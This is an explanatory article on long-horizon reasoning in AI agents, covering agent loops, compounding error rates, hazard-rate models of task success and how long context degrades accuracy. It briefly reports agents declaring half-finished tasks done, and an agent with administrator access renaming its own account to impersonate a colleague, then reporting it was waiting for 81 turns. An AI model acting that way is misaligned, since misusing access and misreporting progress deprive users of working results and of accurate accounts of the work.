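# Long-horizon reasoning in AI systems: keeping to a goal over extended, complex tasks

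## What is a long task for an AI system?

Long-horizon reasoning is the ability of an AI system to pursue one goal through many interdependent steps, while remembering what matters, changing its plan when the facts change and correcting its own mistakes. Much valuable work requires this ability. *UltraHorizon*, a set of test tasks for AI systems by Luo, Zhang and colleagues, gives large software projects, commercial investment and scientific discovery as examples. A system can be very good at the individual steps and still fail at the whole task. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of about 1,500 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) describe models that solve research-level problems in one go but, on a task of several hours, lose track of an earlier decision or declare a half-finished job done.

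By November 2026, the strongest models could finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still fell short of people on work that called for judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reported this from new measurements by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Much of the controlled research on why agents fail used smaller models or models from 2025, so its results are evidence of how agents fail but a poor guide to how much the best systems can now do.

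### From a language model to an agent

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token at a time. Tokens are words or fragments of words that the software turns into numbers. When someone asks a chatbot a question, the answer is the model's continuation of the question. Many recent models write out intermediate reasoning, which researchers call thinking, before they answer or act. In a long sum, for instance, the thinking might include the subtotals.

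A model can only take into account what fits into its context window, the limited amount of text it can process at once. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Context windows* compares the window to a working memory. Nearly everything counts towards the limit, including the instructions, the conversation so far, any documents, the tool descriptions, the model's thinking and its answer. As of mid-2026, Anthropic's larger models have windows of a million tokens, very roughly 750,000 English words. The company's older models lose their earlier thinking when the user sends a new message, but on most newer ones the software keeps it, so it takes up room like any other text.

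A language model by itself only produces text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are functions that the surrounding software performs for it, such as running a command, opening a file or searching the web. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and the software carries it out and returns the result as text. An agent is a language model running in a loop of these requests and results. The scaffold, which some researchers call a harness, is the software that runs the loop and supplies the tools.

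*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes one pass through the loop in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. Suppose a user asks for a diagram in a project's README, the file that introduces the project. The scaffold builds a prompt from general instructions, a list of tools, a note on the agent's working folder and permissions, and the user's request. The model responds with a request to read the README. The scaffold runs the command and adds both the request and the file's contents to the record. It then sends the whole record, now longer, back to the model, which uses it to choose the next action. The cycle repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of a tool request.

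In Codex, each call to the model starts from the record alone, so the agent loses any finding that is neither in the record nor in a file it can reopen. The record also keeps growing. Bolin notes that an agent might make hundreds of tool calls for a single request and exhaust the context window. To prevent this, Codex uses compaction, which replaces the record with a shorter stand-in once it passes a certain length. The agent then continues from the stand-in.

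The loop stops when the model writes a closing message, whether or not the work is finished. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built office-style tasks of increasing size and found that on the larger ones, agents more often submitted unsuccessful final answers with much of the work undone and tool calls still available.

### Dependence between steps

A long-horizon task is one in which later steps build on the results of earlier ones, over enough rounds that success depends on keeping track of those results. Neither the number of steps nor the hours a task takes works well as a definition. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) argue that no single step count can define such a task. They call a task long-horizon when the result depends on whether the agent, over many rounds of action, retains earlier information, respects the links between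 steps and recovers from problems. Liu and colleagues similarly emphasize that later activities depend on earlier outputs and on changes to things that all the steps share.

Moving a large program from one database to another is a clear example of a long task. The agent has to find every place where the program reads or writes data, decide how the old tables correspond to the new ones, rewrite the code, transfer the data and test the result. An early decision about how to store dates constrains every later query that uses them. If a test near the end shows that the new database treats missing values differently, the agent has to know which of the finished files need rework.

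In a long-horizon task, later steps depend on earlier ones. METR's example is repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Summarizing a thousand unrelated articles may take just as long, but a mistake in one summary does not affect the next, and a thousand copies of the model could write one each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* likewise treats a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A very long prompt may strain the context window, but it does not make a task long-horizon. For example, searching ten million words for a few facts does not qualify, because many readers could divide the text among them. Running a command that takes six hours to copy a disk does not qualify either, because the agent acts once and reads one result.

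The boundary is not perfectly sharp. The thousand summaries depend on one another if they must all use the same name for the same thing, or if a final report has to reconcile them. An agent can also create dependence that the work does not require. If it writes all the summaries in one conversation, the early ones stay in its record while it writes the late ones, and a bad habit in the first twenty can spread to the rest. The length of a job therefore depends partly on how someone sets it up.

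Other researchers define the term by counting steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) define a long-horizon task as one that needs a large number of steps, and Chen and colleagues likewise count the sequential decisions or actions that a task requires. A count has the advantage that an experimenter can control it. It also differs less from dependence than it appears to, because each step in the experiments of Sinha and colleagues updates a running total, so each added step adds a dependence. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) objects more radically that no universal definition will be sufficient, because horizons differ so much in scale between domains and failures differ so much in kind. That seems right about any fixed threshold, since forty steps may be a lot in one line of work and trivial in another. The objection is weaker against a definition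 based on dependence, which can distinguish the database from the summaries without a threshold.

### Planning, execution and knowledge

When an agent fails at a long task, it helps to identify the kind of failure. Sinha and colleagues separate planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) from execution (carrying them out), and both from knowledge of how to do each type of step. In their example, an agent that books flights has a page of search results and has to pick the flight that suits the traveller. A reasonable plan is to check the times, baggage allowance and airline reviews for every flight, then apply any discounts or reward schemes, and finally choose by cost and travel time. At each step, the agent retrieves a piece of information and combines it with what it has so far.

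The agent could book the wrong flight for several reasons. Its plan might be faulty, for example if it compares prices before checking baggage fees. It might lack knowledge, such as how the reward scheme works. Or it might have a sound plan and all the knowledge it needs but make an error in execution, such as recording the eighteenth flight's price for the nineteenth. The traveller sees only the bad booking, so they cannot tell which kind of failure caused it.

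Sinha and colleagues think that people often misdiagnose why models fail at long tasks. Shojaee and colleagues had found that models with thinking eventually fail as a task gets longer, and took this as a sign that their reasoning was partly an illusion. Sinha and colleagues reply that those models followed the correct plan for many steps before going wrong, so they must have known it. To test whether models still fail when they don't have to supply the plan or the knowledge, they gave models a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with numbers, named one or more words at each turn, and asked for the running total. With the plan given by the words and the knowledge by the dictionary, the models only had to look up numbers and add them. Models that made almost no mistakes on the first step still gave wrong totals as the turns went on.

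This shows that execution can fail by itself, but not that it is the most common failure in practice, where nobody hands the agent a finished plan. Wang and colleagues looked for where the fault first entered in 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 34 runs it entered while an agent was issuing or carrying out an action, in 24 while an agent was choosing or revising a plan or an action, and in 13 at the outset, when the goal and its limits were being set. Another 10 began when an agent misread or failed to take in a result. A language model classified the faults, and the line between a bad choice and a badly executed one is often a matter of judgment, so the exact figures deserve little weight. Still, planning faults clearly accounted for more than a few of the failures.

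### What a long task demands

An agent on a long task has to keep to its goal, track the state of the work, revise its plan, and notice and fix its errors. These abilities also help on short tasks, but an agent can often succeed at those without them.

An agent's goal usually appears near the start of a record that grows with every action. The goal includes any conditions given with it, such as "keep the old database running until we have checked the new one". The agent must still follow those conditions after interruptions and after compaction has shortened the record. Departing from the goal without good reason is called goal drift.

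The state of the work is separate from the goal. An agent can remember that it is supposed to move a database but not know which tables it has already moved. In *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), this state consists of the requirements still to satisfy, the actions already completed, the files or other products that exist so far, and the facts the agent has discovered about its surroundings.

*Long-Horizon Autonomy*, a chapter of an online survey of agents, points out that files, web pages and people's preferences can all change during a long run and make earlier observations false. An agent then needs to revise its plan, and it can do so without departing from its goal. Chen and colleagues define coherence as consistency with a single *evolving* picture of the goal and the plan. By that standard, an agent that sticks to a plan that no longer fits the facts also lacks coherence.

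An error need not ruin a long task if the agent catches it in time. But repair can be difficult because some actions affect more than the agent's own files. Wang and colleagues warn that when software returns an agent to an earlier saved state, the agent may repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments.

They also retell a run in which most of this went wrong at once. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up in the directory, then sent the question to somebody else and waited. It spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting, and never copied the code.

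The agent still remembered its goal, at least in the ordinary sense, since it was waiting for the reply it needed. But it falsely believed that Alex had received the question. It did not act on either of the two observations in the record that contained evidence of the mistake, and it tried nothing else during 81 turns of silence.

### Steps, text and human time

People describe the length of a task by the number of steps, by the amount of text that the agent has to process, or by the time that the work would take a person. These measures often rise together, which makes them easy to confuse. The earlier examples pull them apart (the sizes are only illustrative):

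| Work | Steps | Text | Human working time | Long-horizon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a large program to a new database | Hundreds or more | May exceed the context window | Weeks | Yes |
| A thousand unrelated summaries | A thousand or more | May exceed the context window | Weeks | No |
| One command that runs for six hours | One | A few lines | A minute | No |
| One question about a very long document | One or a few | Close to the whole window | Days of reading | No |

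Steps are the natural unit for studying how errors accumulate. In the heaviest setting of Luo and colleagues' benchmark, runs averaged more than 400 tool calls. But such a count reflects both the length of the task and the inefficiency of the agent. Wang and colleagues distinguish the number of steps a task requires from the number an agent takes, because repeated failures can turn a task of twenty operations into a run of eighty. Steps also differ in their consequences. The agent that was waiting for Alex took 98 actions, and only two of them, renaming the account and messaging the wrong person, changed anything outside the agent.

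The amount of text matters because of the context window. The same runs in *UltraHorizon* averaged more than 200,000 tokens, which would fit into the largest windows of 2026. Runs of Vending-Bench, in which an agent manages a simulated vending business, exceed 20 million tokens, though Wang and colleagues cite it as a case where the individual decisions are simple. Chen and colleagues distinguish long context, which is a property of a model, from long horizon, a property of a task, and long-term memory, a property of the whole system. A model with a small window can work through a long task if its scaffold summarizes well. Even a very large window doesn't carry information over from the previous day if every session starts with an empty context.

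METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. It has skilled professionals attempt most of its tasks, and a model's time horizon is usually the task length at which METR expects the model to succeed 50% of the time. An eight-hour time horizon therefore refers to the person's working time, not the agent's. On tasks that they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a piece of code in one attempt, and they have less to look up. METR's professionals come to each task without background knowledge of the project, like a new employee or a freelancer, so someone who already knew the code would probably need less time.

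## How do small error rates add up over many steps?

An agent that seldom makes mistakes can still fail most of its long tasks, because a long task gives it many chances to make one. Suppose that an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, its step accuracy, and that one wrong step ruins the task. The probability that it completes two steps is p × p, and the probability that it completes n steps is pⁿ. With a step accuracy of 99%, it completes 10 steps about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time and 500 steps less than 1% of the time.

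The same formula gives the horizon length, which is the number of steps a model can complete without error at a chosen success rate s. Setting pⁿ equal to s and taking logarithms gives n × ln(p) = ln(s), so

n = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

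The table can be read as a warning. An error rate of one in a thousand would be excellent in most kinds of work, but an agent with that rate has only about a 50% chance of completing a 693-step task. For a 99% chance of success, the task can be no longer than ten steps.

Sinha and colleagues emphasize instead that small gains in step accuracy can greatly extend a model's horizon, the number of steps it can complete with a 50% chance of success. Going from 99% to 99.9% accuracy would look like stagnation on a test of single questions, but it makes the horizon ten times as long. When errors are rare, the horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. A good model can therefore keep doubling its horizon by moving from 99% to 99.5% and then to 99.75%. The effect is much weaker for poor models, since raising step accuracy from 50% to 60% extends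 the horizon only from one step to about 1.4. Task length can thus grow rapidly even as gains on short tests shrink, though the formula does not predict how hard each halving of the error rate will be to achieve.

### LeCun's argument

In 2023 Yann LeCun, an AI researcher at New York University and Meta, argued that current language models are doomed because they are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time. He made the argument in the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness' debate *Do Language Models Need Sensory Grounding for Meaning and Understanding?* He reasoned that if each token has probability e of taking the text outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. In posts reproduced on a Japanese web page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun wrote that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem. He proposed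 that models stop being autoregressive.

LeCun presented the formula "assuming independence of errors", according to slides quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, reports that LeCun called this a strong assumption in a 2024 interview. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether the assumptions hold for the systems people use in practice.

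The algebra of compounding errors applies to a bookkeeper who makes one uncorrected mistake in every thousand entries just as it does to a language model. It assumes that errors are independent, that accuracy is the same at every step, and that mistakes are never corrected.

### Do errors occur independently?

For a given average accuracy, errors cause fewer long tasks to fail when they are concentrated in a few runs than when they are spread evenly across all runs. For example, an agent that copies figures from invoices might misread the layout in one run out of a hundred and get every line wrong, but make no mistakes in the other 99. Its average step accuracy is 99%, and it completes a 500-step task 99% of the time, whereas the formula for independent errors predicts less than 1%.

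Current models' errors are partly clustered. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants in a family correctly on four tries each, the average for those five models fell to 85.8%. If their errors were independent, it would have fallen to between about 52% and 72%, because each family requires 16 correct answers.

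That is a large drop, but independent errors would have caused a larger one. At those accuracies, sixteen independent answers would all be right only about 60% of the time. The errors clustered mostly in repeated tries at the same question. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most reliable model, was right 97.8% of the time on a single try and 97.5% of the time on four tries in a row, while independent errors would have given about 91%. It mostly failed the same few questions every time. Errors on different variants in a family were much closer to independent. For the twelve best models, success on whole families was only 2 to 8 percentage points above what independent errors would give. An agent that retries a step it got wrong may therefore get it wrong again, while errors over a series of different steps may add up more as the formula predicts.

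The 97% figure can't be used as the value of p for today's best models. The formula would then give them a horizon of about 23 steps at 50% success, yet agents can finish a week of expert work. One reason for the mismatch is that Kelly and colleagues chose questions that models find hard, keeping only those that at least one model on a test panel had failed. Errors of visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and these matter little to an agent that is editing code. The models also had to answer in a single turn without tools, so they could not run a test and discover a mistake. A whole question is also not the same unit as a step in a task. People working without tools answered about 91% of the original questions correctly, which the formula would turn into an implausible horizon of seven steps for a person.

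### Is accuracy constant?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) offers some support for the simple formula. It analysed 10,664 trajectories and compared three shapes for the decline in success as tasks grow: a constant proportional loss per step (pⁿ), a straight line, and a threshold. The first fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold, where strong models stayed almost perfect up to a critical length and then fell sharply. The kind of task mattered almost as much as the model, so a model's accuracy per step depends on the task.

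Accuracy can change within a run even when a constant error rate fits the overall curve well. In the running-total experiment of Sinha and colleagues, accuracy fell as the turns went on. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models they tested without thinking, was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns. At a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that would have taken 69 turns. Rising error rates make the overall curve steeper, while differences in difficulty between tasks make it flatter, so the two effects can partly cancel out.

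### What repair does to the formula

The third assumption, that no mistake is ever repaired, is the least realistic for an agent that can check its work. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine errors in ten before they affect anything else. Only 0.1% of its steps then leave an error behind:

0.01 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.001

Catching and correcting errors can help an agent complete longer tasks just as much as making fewer errors. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any uncorrected error fails the task, it has about a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. If it also corrects 9 in 10 of its errors, its effective accuracy rises to 99.9% per step, and it has the same chance of completing 693 steps. If it corrects 99 in 100, that number rises to 6,931.

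Checks can also do harm. If the same agent spoils one sound step in a thousand by "correcting" it, the total rate of lasting errors is about 0.2%, and the horizon shrinks from 693 steps to about 348. The calculation also assumes that the agent catches each error immediately. An error found fifty steps later may have spread to much of the work done since.

This kind of repair lowers the error rate but doesn't change the shape of LeCun's curve, because if a constant share of errors goes uncaught, the chance of success still falls towards zero as tasks get longer. Repairing errors at later steps can change the shape. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of introducing an error while the work is correct, and a 10% chance of removing the error and all its effects while one is present. The probability that the work is correct then levels off at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%, as the number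 of steps grows. This only works when the damage is reversible, so it would not apply to an agent that has paid the wrong supplier.

Language models can repair at least some of their errors as they write. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* points out that a model can write down a wrong answer, reconsider it and finish with the right one. The chance of error can therefore fall as the text gets longer. Kelly and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Neon was right 96.9% of the time when it used an average of 787 thinking tokens, and 96.8% when it used 9,852. If every token had carried the same independent risk of an error the model couldn't recover from, writing over twelve times as many tokens would have cut its accuracy to about 67%.

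Another contributor to that discussion defends a stronger version of LeCun's argument, based on how models learn. A model trained to imitate human writing sees few examples of the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. If it writes in a chess commentary that "the queen was captured" when the queen is still on the board, it has to continue from a text unlike those it learned from, which makes further errors more likely. The contributor concedes that a model could stay on course if its training included enough of its own mistakes and their corrections, but doubts that anyone could assemble so much data. This is a serious objection to imitation alone, but a much weaker one to reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training makes the rewarded behaviour more likely. The model's own mistakes then come up during training, without anyone having to write them out.

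The argument is a good reason to expect trouble on long tasks, but it doesn't show that autoregressive models are doomed. Even under its assumptions, the task length at which they fail depends on the error rate that remains after repair, and the argument requires only that this rate be above zero.

### The half-life model

Steps are hard to count in real work, where one person's single step is another's ten. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the same idea to the time that a person would need for the task. The model uses a hazard rate, which is the risk of failing in the next minute of the task for an agent that has not failed yet. If the hazard rate has a constant value λ, the chance of completing a task of length t is

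S(t) = e^(−λt)

Ord calls an agent's 50% time horizon its half-life because radioactive atoms decay along the same curve. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-day task has a 25% chance of completing a two-day task.

The model also predicts how far the horizon shrinks when users demand more reliability. The task length for a success rate s is −ln(s)/λ. When we divide the 80% horizon by the 50% horizon, λ cancels:

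ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The 80% horizon should therefore be just under a third of the 50% horizon for every agent. If an agent has an 80% chance of completing each of three stretches of work, its chance of completing all three is 0.8³ = 0.512, or about 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of eight hours would have an 80% horizon of about 2.6 hours and a 99% horizon of about seven minutes.

METR's measurements show a bigger gap between the 80% and 50% horizons than a constant hazard predicts, which is a ratio of about a third. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) found that 80% horizons were between a sixth and a quarter as long as 50% horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the 80% horizon was 15 minutes and the 50% horizon was 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough to a third given the noise in the data. But METR's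 whole range is below the prediction, so the agents failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard would suggest.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks could produce this gap even if the hazard is constant within every task. Suppose that half the tasks of any given length are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes, and half are easy, with a half-life of four hours:

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Average |
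|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 63% | 97% | 80% |
| 45 minutes | 13% | 88% | 50% |

The 80% horizon is now 10 minutes and the 50% horizon is 45 minutes, a ratio of 0.22. The hard tasks lower the average success rate early, and the easy ones then slow its decline. Ord mentions this possibility in a footnote, and Kwa and colleagues report that tasks taking people equally long vary widely in difficulty for models.

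The results for people didn't fit a constant hazard either. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would imply a success rate of about 6% at twelve hours, but theirs was still above 20%. People may be better than agents at recovering from errors. But the data also pool people of different ability, which flattens the curve in the same way as pooling different tasks.

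### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

By February 2026 Ord had abandoned the constant hazard. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord accepted a new analysis that had fitted a more flexible curve, the Weibull distribution, to METR's data:

S(t) = e^(−(t/c)^k)

Here c sets the overall timescale. The hazard falls over time when k is below 1, stays constant when k is 1, and rises when k is above 1. The estimates of k for AI models clustered around 0.6, and the estimate for people was about 0.37. Taken at face value, these estimates mean that the longer an agent has worked without failing, the less likely it is to fail in the next minute.

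The Weibull curve and the one METR uses fit the data about equally well, but the Weibull gives a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain, although much useful work requires that level of reliability.

A falling curve across many tasks is weak evidence of a falling hazard within each one, as the mixture of easy and hard tasks shows. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves more generally that if the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, a curve of the type METR fits could come entirely from tasks with constant hazards or from tasks with rising hazards. METR's ratio is typically one fifth, so its success curves cannot distinguish between these cases.

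Repeated runs of the same task can help show whether the hazard changes as the task goes on. If the hazard is constant, the chance that two runs of a one-hour task both succeed equals the chance that one run of a two-hour task succeeds, provided the tasks are equally hard per minute. If the hazard rises, the second hour is riskier than the first, so the two short runs are more likely to both succeed than the long run is to succeed, and if it falls, they are less likely to. Zhao applied this comparison to METR's data and found no statistically clear case of a falling hazard in the main analyses. For some of the strongest models, the results pointed to a rising hazard. The evidence for a rise was weaker in METR's newer data, where it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had been timed on.

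The comparison assumes that the first hour of a two-hour task is as hard as a one-hour task, but Zhao found that this is not always true. In a controlled test, Zhao gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 100 chains of sums in which each result fed into the next. The model worked through each chain at two lengths, eight times at each length. When the task ended after 24 steps, the model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs. When the task went on to 48 steps, it got those same first 24 right in only 573. A second small model, gpt-oss-20b, showed the same pattern. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

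A longer task can therefore be harder from early on. Testers cannot distinguish this from a risk of failure that rises during the task if they only record which tasks an agent finished. Zhao suggests that they also record whether each run is still correct at fixed points, using tasks of different lengths that begin with the same steps.

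## Why do models make more mistakes as the record of their work grows?

A model's accuracy can fall during a task even when every step is equally hard. This is partly because the model has to take into account the record of its work, which grows with each step. A longer record can reduce accuracy regardless of its content (long-context degradation). Models tend to make more errors after seeing their own earlier errors (self-conditioning). They may also make an assumption before they have all the facts, and keep building on it after the facts arrive.

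In real work these causes occur together. An agent two hundred actions into moving a database has a long record, which probably contains a few slips and perhaps a wrong guess about how the old system stored dates. If it then writes a faulty query, we can't tell from the query alone whether the length, the slips or the guess caused the fault. We need to know because the remedies differ. Shortening the record reduces the effect of length, for example, but doesn't correct a wrong guess that the shorter record repeats. Researchers have therefore built artificial tasks in which they can change one cause and hold the others fixed.

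### A running total

The running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, in which a model looks up the number for each word it is given and adds it to a total, can separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors. In the main experiment the model gets one word per turn and may reply only with the new total. Here are five turns, with values from the researchers' sample prompt and an invented slip at turn 3:

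| Turn | Word | Value | Correct total | Model's total | Correct update? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | Yes |
| 2 | coach | −31 | 57 | 57 | Yes |
| 3 | doubt | −64 | −7 | −17 | No |
| 4 | cable | −32 | −39 | −49 | Yes |
| 5 | adult | 84 | 45 | 35 | Yes |

After the slip, the model adds the next two numbers correctly, but to the wrong total. Task accuracy is the share of runs without any mistake so far, so this run counts as a failure from turn 3 onwards. Turn accuracy measures only whether the model updated its own previous total correctly, which it did in four of the five turns. An inherited error lowers task accuracy but not turn accuracy. If turn accuracy also falls, the model is making new errors more often.

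Sinha and colleagues ran the task on Qwen3 and Gemma3, two families of open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Larger models kept going for many more turns, but turn accuracy still fell during the run, so inherited errors did not account for all the mistakes.

The models looked up numbers and added them almost perfectly over long runs when the two skills were tested separately, so the arithmetic was not the problem. Accuracy declined slowly when the models received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total. It declined much faster when they also had to look up each number.

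### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested why turn accuracy falls by replacing the model's earlier answers with their own, making a chosen share of them wrong, and measuring turn accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the first turn even when every earlier answer was correct. The model's own mistakes cannot explain that loss, which leaves the length of the record. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, and because the length had not changed, this further drop came from the errors themselves.

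Larger models largely overcame the effect of length, but not the effect of earlier errors. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a clean history, but became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this follows from how language models learn. A model trains largely by predicting the most likely next text, and after a page of wrong sums, another wrong sum is likely. The same tendency lets a model pick up a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. Larger models are better at this, which would explain why they are still affected by earlier errors. The experiment demonstrates the effect but does not establish this explanation.

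With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Telling Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not protect them from earlier mistakes. One possible reason for the difference is that reinforcement learning teaches thinking models to aim for a right answer instead of a likely continuation. Another is that the software deleted the thinking from earlier turns, so the model approached each turn afresh. The researchers read some of the thinking, and it did not refer back to earlier answers. If the deletion helped, thinking may protect many newer systems less, because they keep earlier thinking in the record.

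Sinha and colleagues also tried hiding earlier errors by showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns. The fewer turns it saw, the longer it stayed accurate. Asking models to check their previous total before each update worked less well. Gemma3 models improved in the early turns, but the checks used up their context window and their accuracy then collapsed. Qwen3 models with thinking barely improved, often because they made mistakes while checking.

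Hiding old turns suits this task unusually well, since the latest total contains everything the model needs from the past. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* found the opposite on tasks such as keeping several account balances. For each doubling of the number of steps, the log-odds of success fell by 0.44 with the full record and by 0.69 with a shortened one. The paper concludes that the number of steps causes the decline and the length of the context does not. The comparison doesn't establish this, because shortening a record also changes the information available to the model, and the harm from lost information could hide a benefit from the shorter text. The models were also mostly older ones, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

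The same paper reports that accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third. Agents rarely recovered after an error, so part of this fall may come from earlier errors carried forward. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) shows that such errors can persist. Serval asked Qwen3-8B, with thinking turned off, to process a series of 400 records and number them as it went. Without interference, the model never miscounted in 8,000 steps. Serval then changed one number in the model's earlier replies to ten more than the true count. In all 20 runs, the model kept counting from the wrong number and never corrected it. When Serval put a reminder of the true count before each later message, the model returned to the true count within two steps in all 20 runs.

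A model that continues counting from a wrong number carries the old error forward but still adds one correctly each time. This differs from self-conditioning, in which the model tends to make new errors. The distinction matters little to someone relying on the result, but it affects how to fix the system. One accurate reminder of the current state can stop an inherited error, while self-conditioning may require a different history or model.

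Outside controlled experiments, the two are hard to tell apart. Sinha and colleagues searched other researchers' annotated records of failed agent runs for agents that kept repeating earlier mistakes. They estimate that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. These are rough figures from a manual search. An agent may repeat a failed search because it cannot come up with a better one, and the researchers caution that whether a step in such tasks is correct is often a matter of judgment.

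They also caution that the running-total task has one correct plan and very few possible actions, and that its measure of task accuracy gives no credit for correcting a mistake. They think improvement on it is necessary but not sufficient for doing well on long real tasks. They describe their results as observations about the models of the time, which further training might change.

In 2025, Sinha and colleagues measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn while getting the sum right at least 80% of the time. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could handle no more than six. With thinking, scores varied widely, from 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 384 for Grok 4, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2,176 for GPT-5. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also leave out self-conditioning across turns, since a model that answers once has no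 earlier answers to look at. An agent with tools could do the sum with a short program, although much real work cannot be turned into one.

### The effect of length alone

A language model draws on earlier text through a mechanism called attention. Whenever it produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, and the weights add up to one. Suppose that a single token matters and gets a thousand times as much weight as each irrelevant one. Among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, it receives half of the total weight:

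1,000 / (1,000 + 1,000) = 50%

Nikolay Savinov of Google DeepMind said in May 2025 that a model with a very long input has to divide its attention across all of it, according to the technology news site The Decoder. For example, suppose a model gives one relevant token 1,000 times as much weight as each irrelevant token. Among 100,000 irrelevant tokens, the relevant one receives about 1% of the attention. This arithmetic only illustrates why length might matter, because real models compute many sets of weights at once and can learn to make them extremely uneven.

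For some years, the usual test of how models handle long inputs was to hide a sentence in a long document and ask the model for it. Most leading models now score almost perfectly on this "needle in a haystack" test. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report by a company that works on information retrieval for AI, argues that the test is too easy because the question and the hidden sentence usually share words. Chroma tested 18 models on harder versions. One question asked for the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, but the document also contained advice from a professor and advice the author no longer believed in. A single decoy of this kind lowered accuracy, and it did more harm in longer documents. Accuracy also fell faster with length when the question and the answer shared fewer words.

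Chroma also asked models 306 questions about past conversations. Each model saw either the full history of about 113,000 tokens or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. Letting models think before answering narrowed the gap but did not close it. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of some tomato saplings. Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the history did not give the dates, although it did.

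A model given the full history has to find the relevant passages and then reason about them, and it might fail at either step. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested the two steps separately. They took short problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the facts and the question. Llama 3.1 8B could still copy out 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems without error, as many as it could without the filler, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the filler with blank space made the drop in accuracy smaller but did not eliminate it.

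In their strictest test, Du and colleagues blocked the model's attention to the filler, so that only the distance between the facts and the question changed. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty fell from 97% to 47% when 30,000 blocked tokens separated the list from the question. Divided attention cannot explain the drop, because the model could not attend to the filler. Du and colleagues link it to earlier findings that training leaves models better at handling some positions in a text than others.

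That result came from a small model. The researchers could not repeat it on commercial models because blocking attention requires access to a model's internals. With blank space, the larger commercial models lost much less accuracy. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 still added the three numbers perfectly at every length. On school mathematics with 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o lost 7 percentage points and Gemini 2.0 gained 6.

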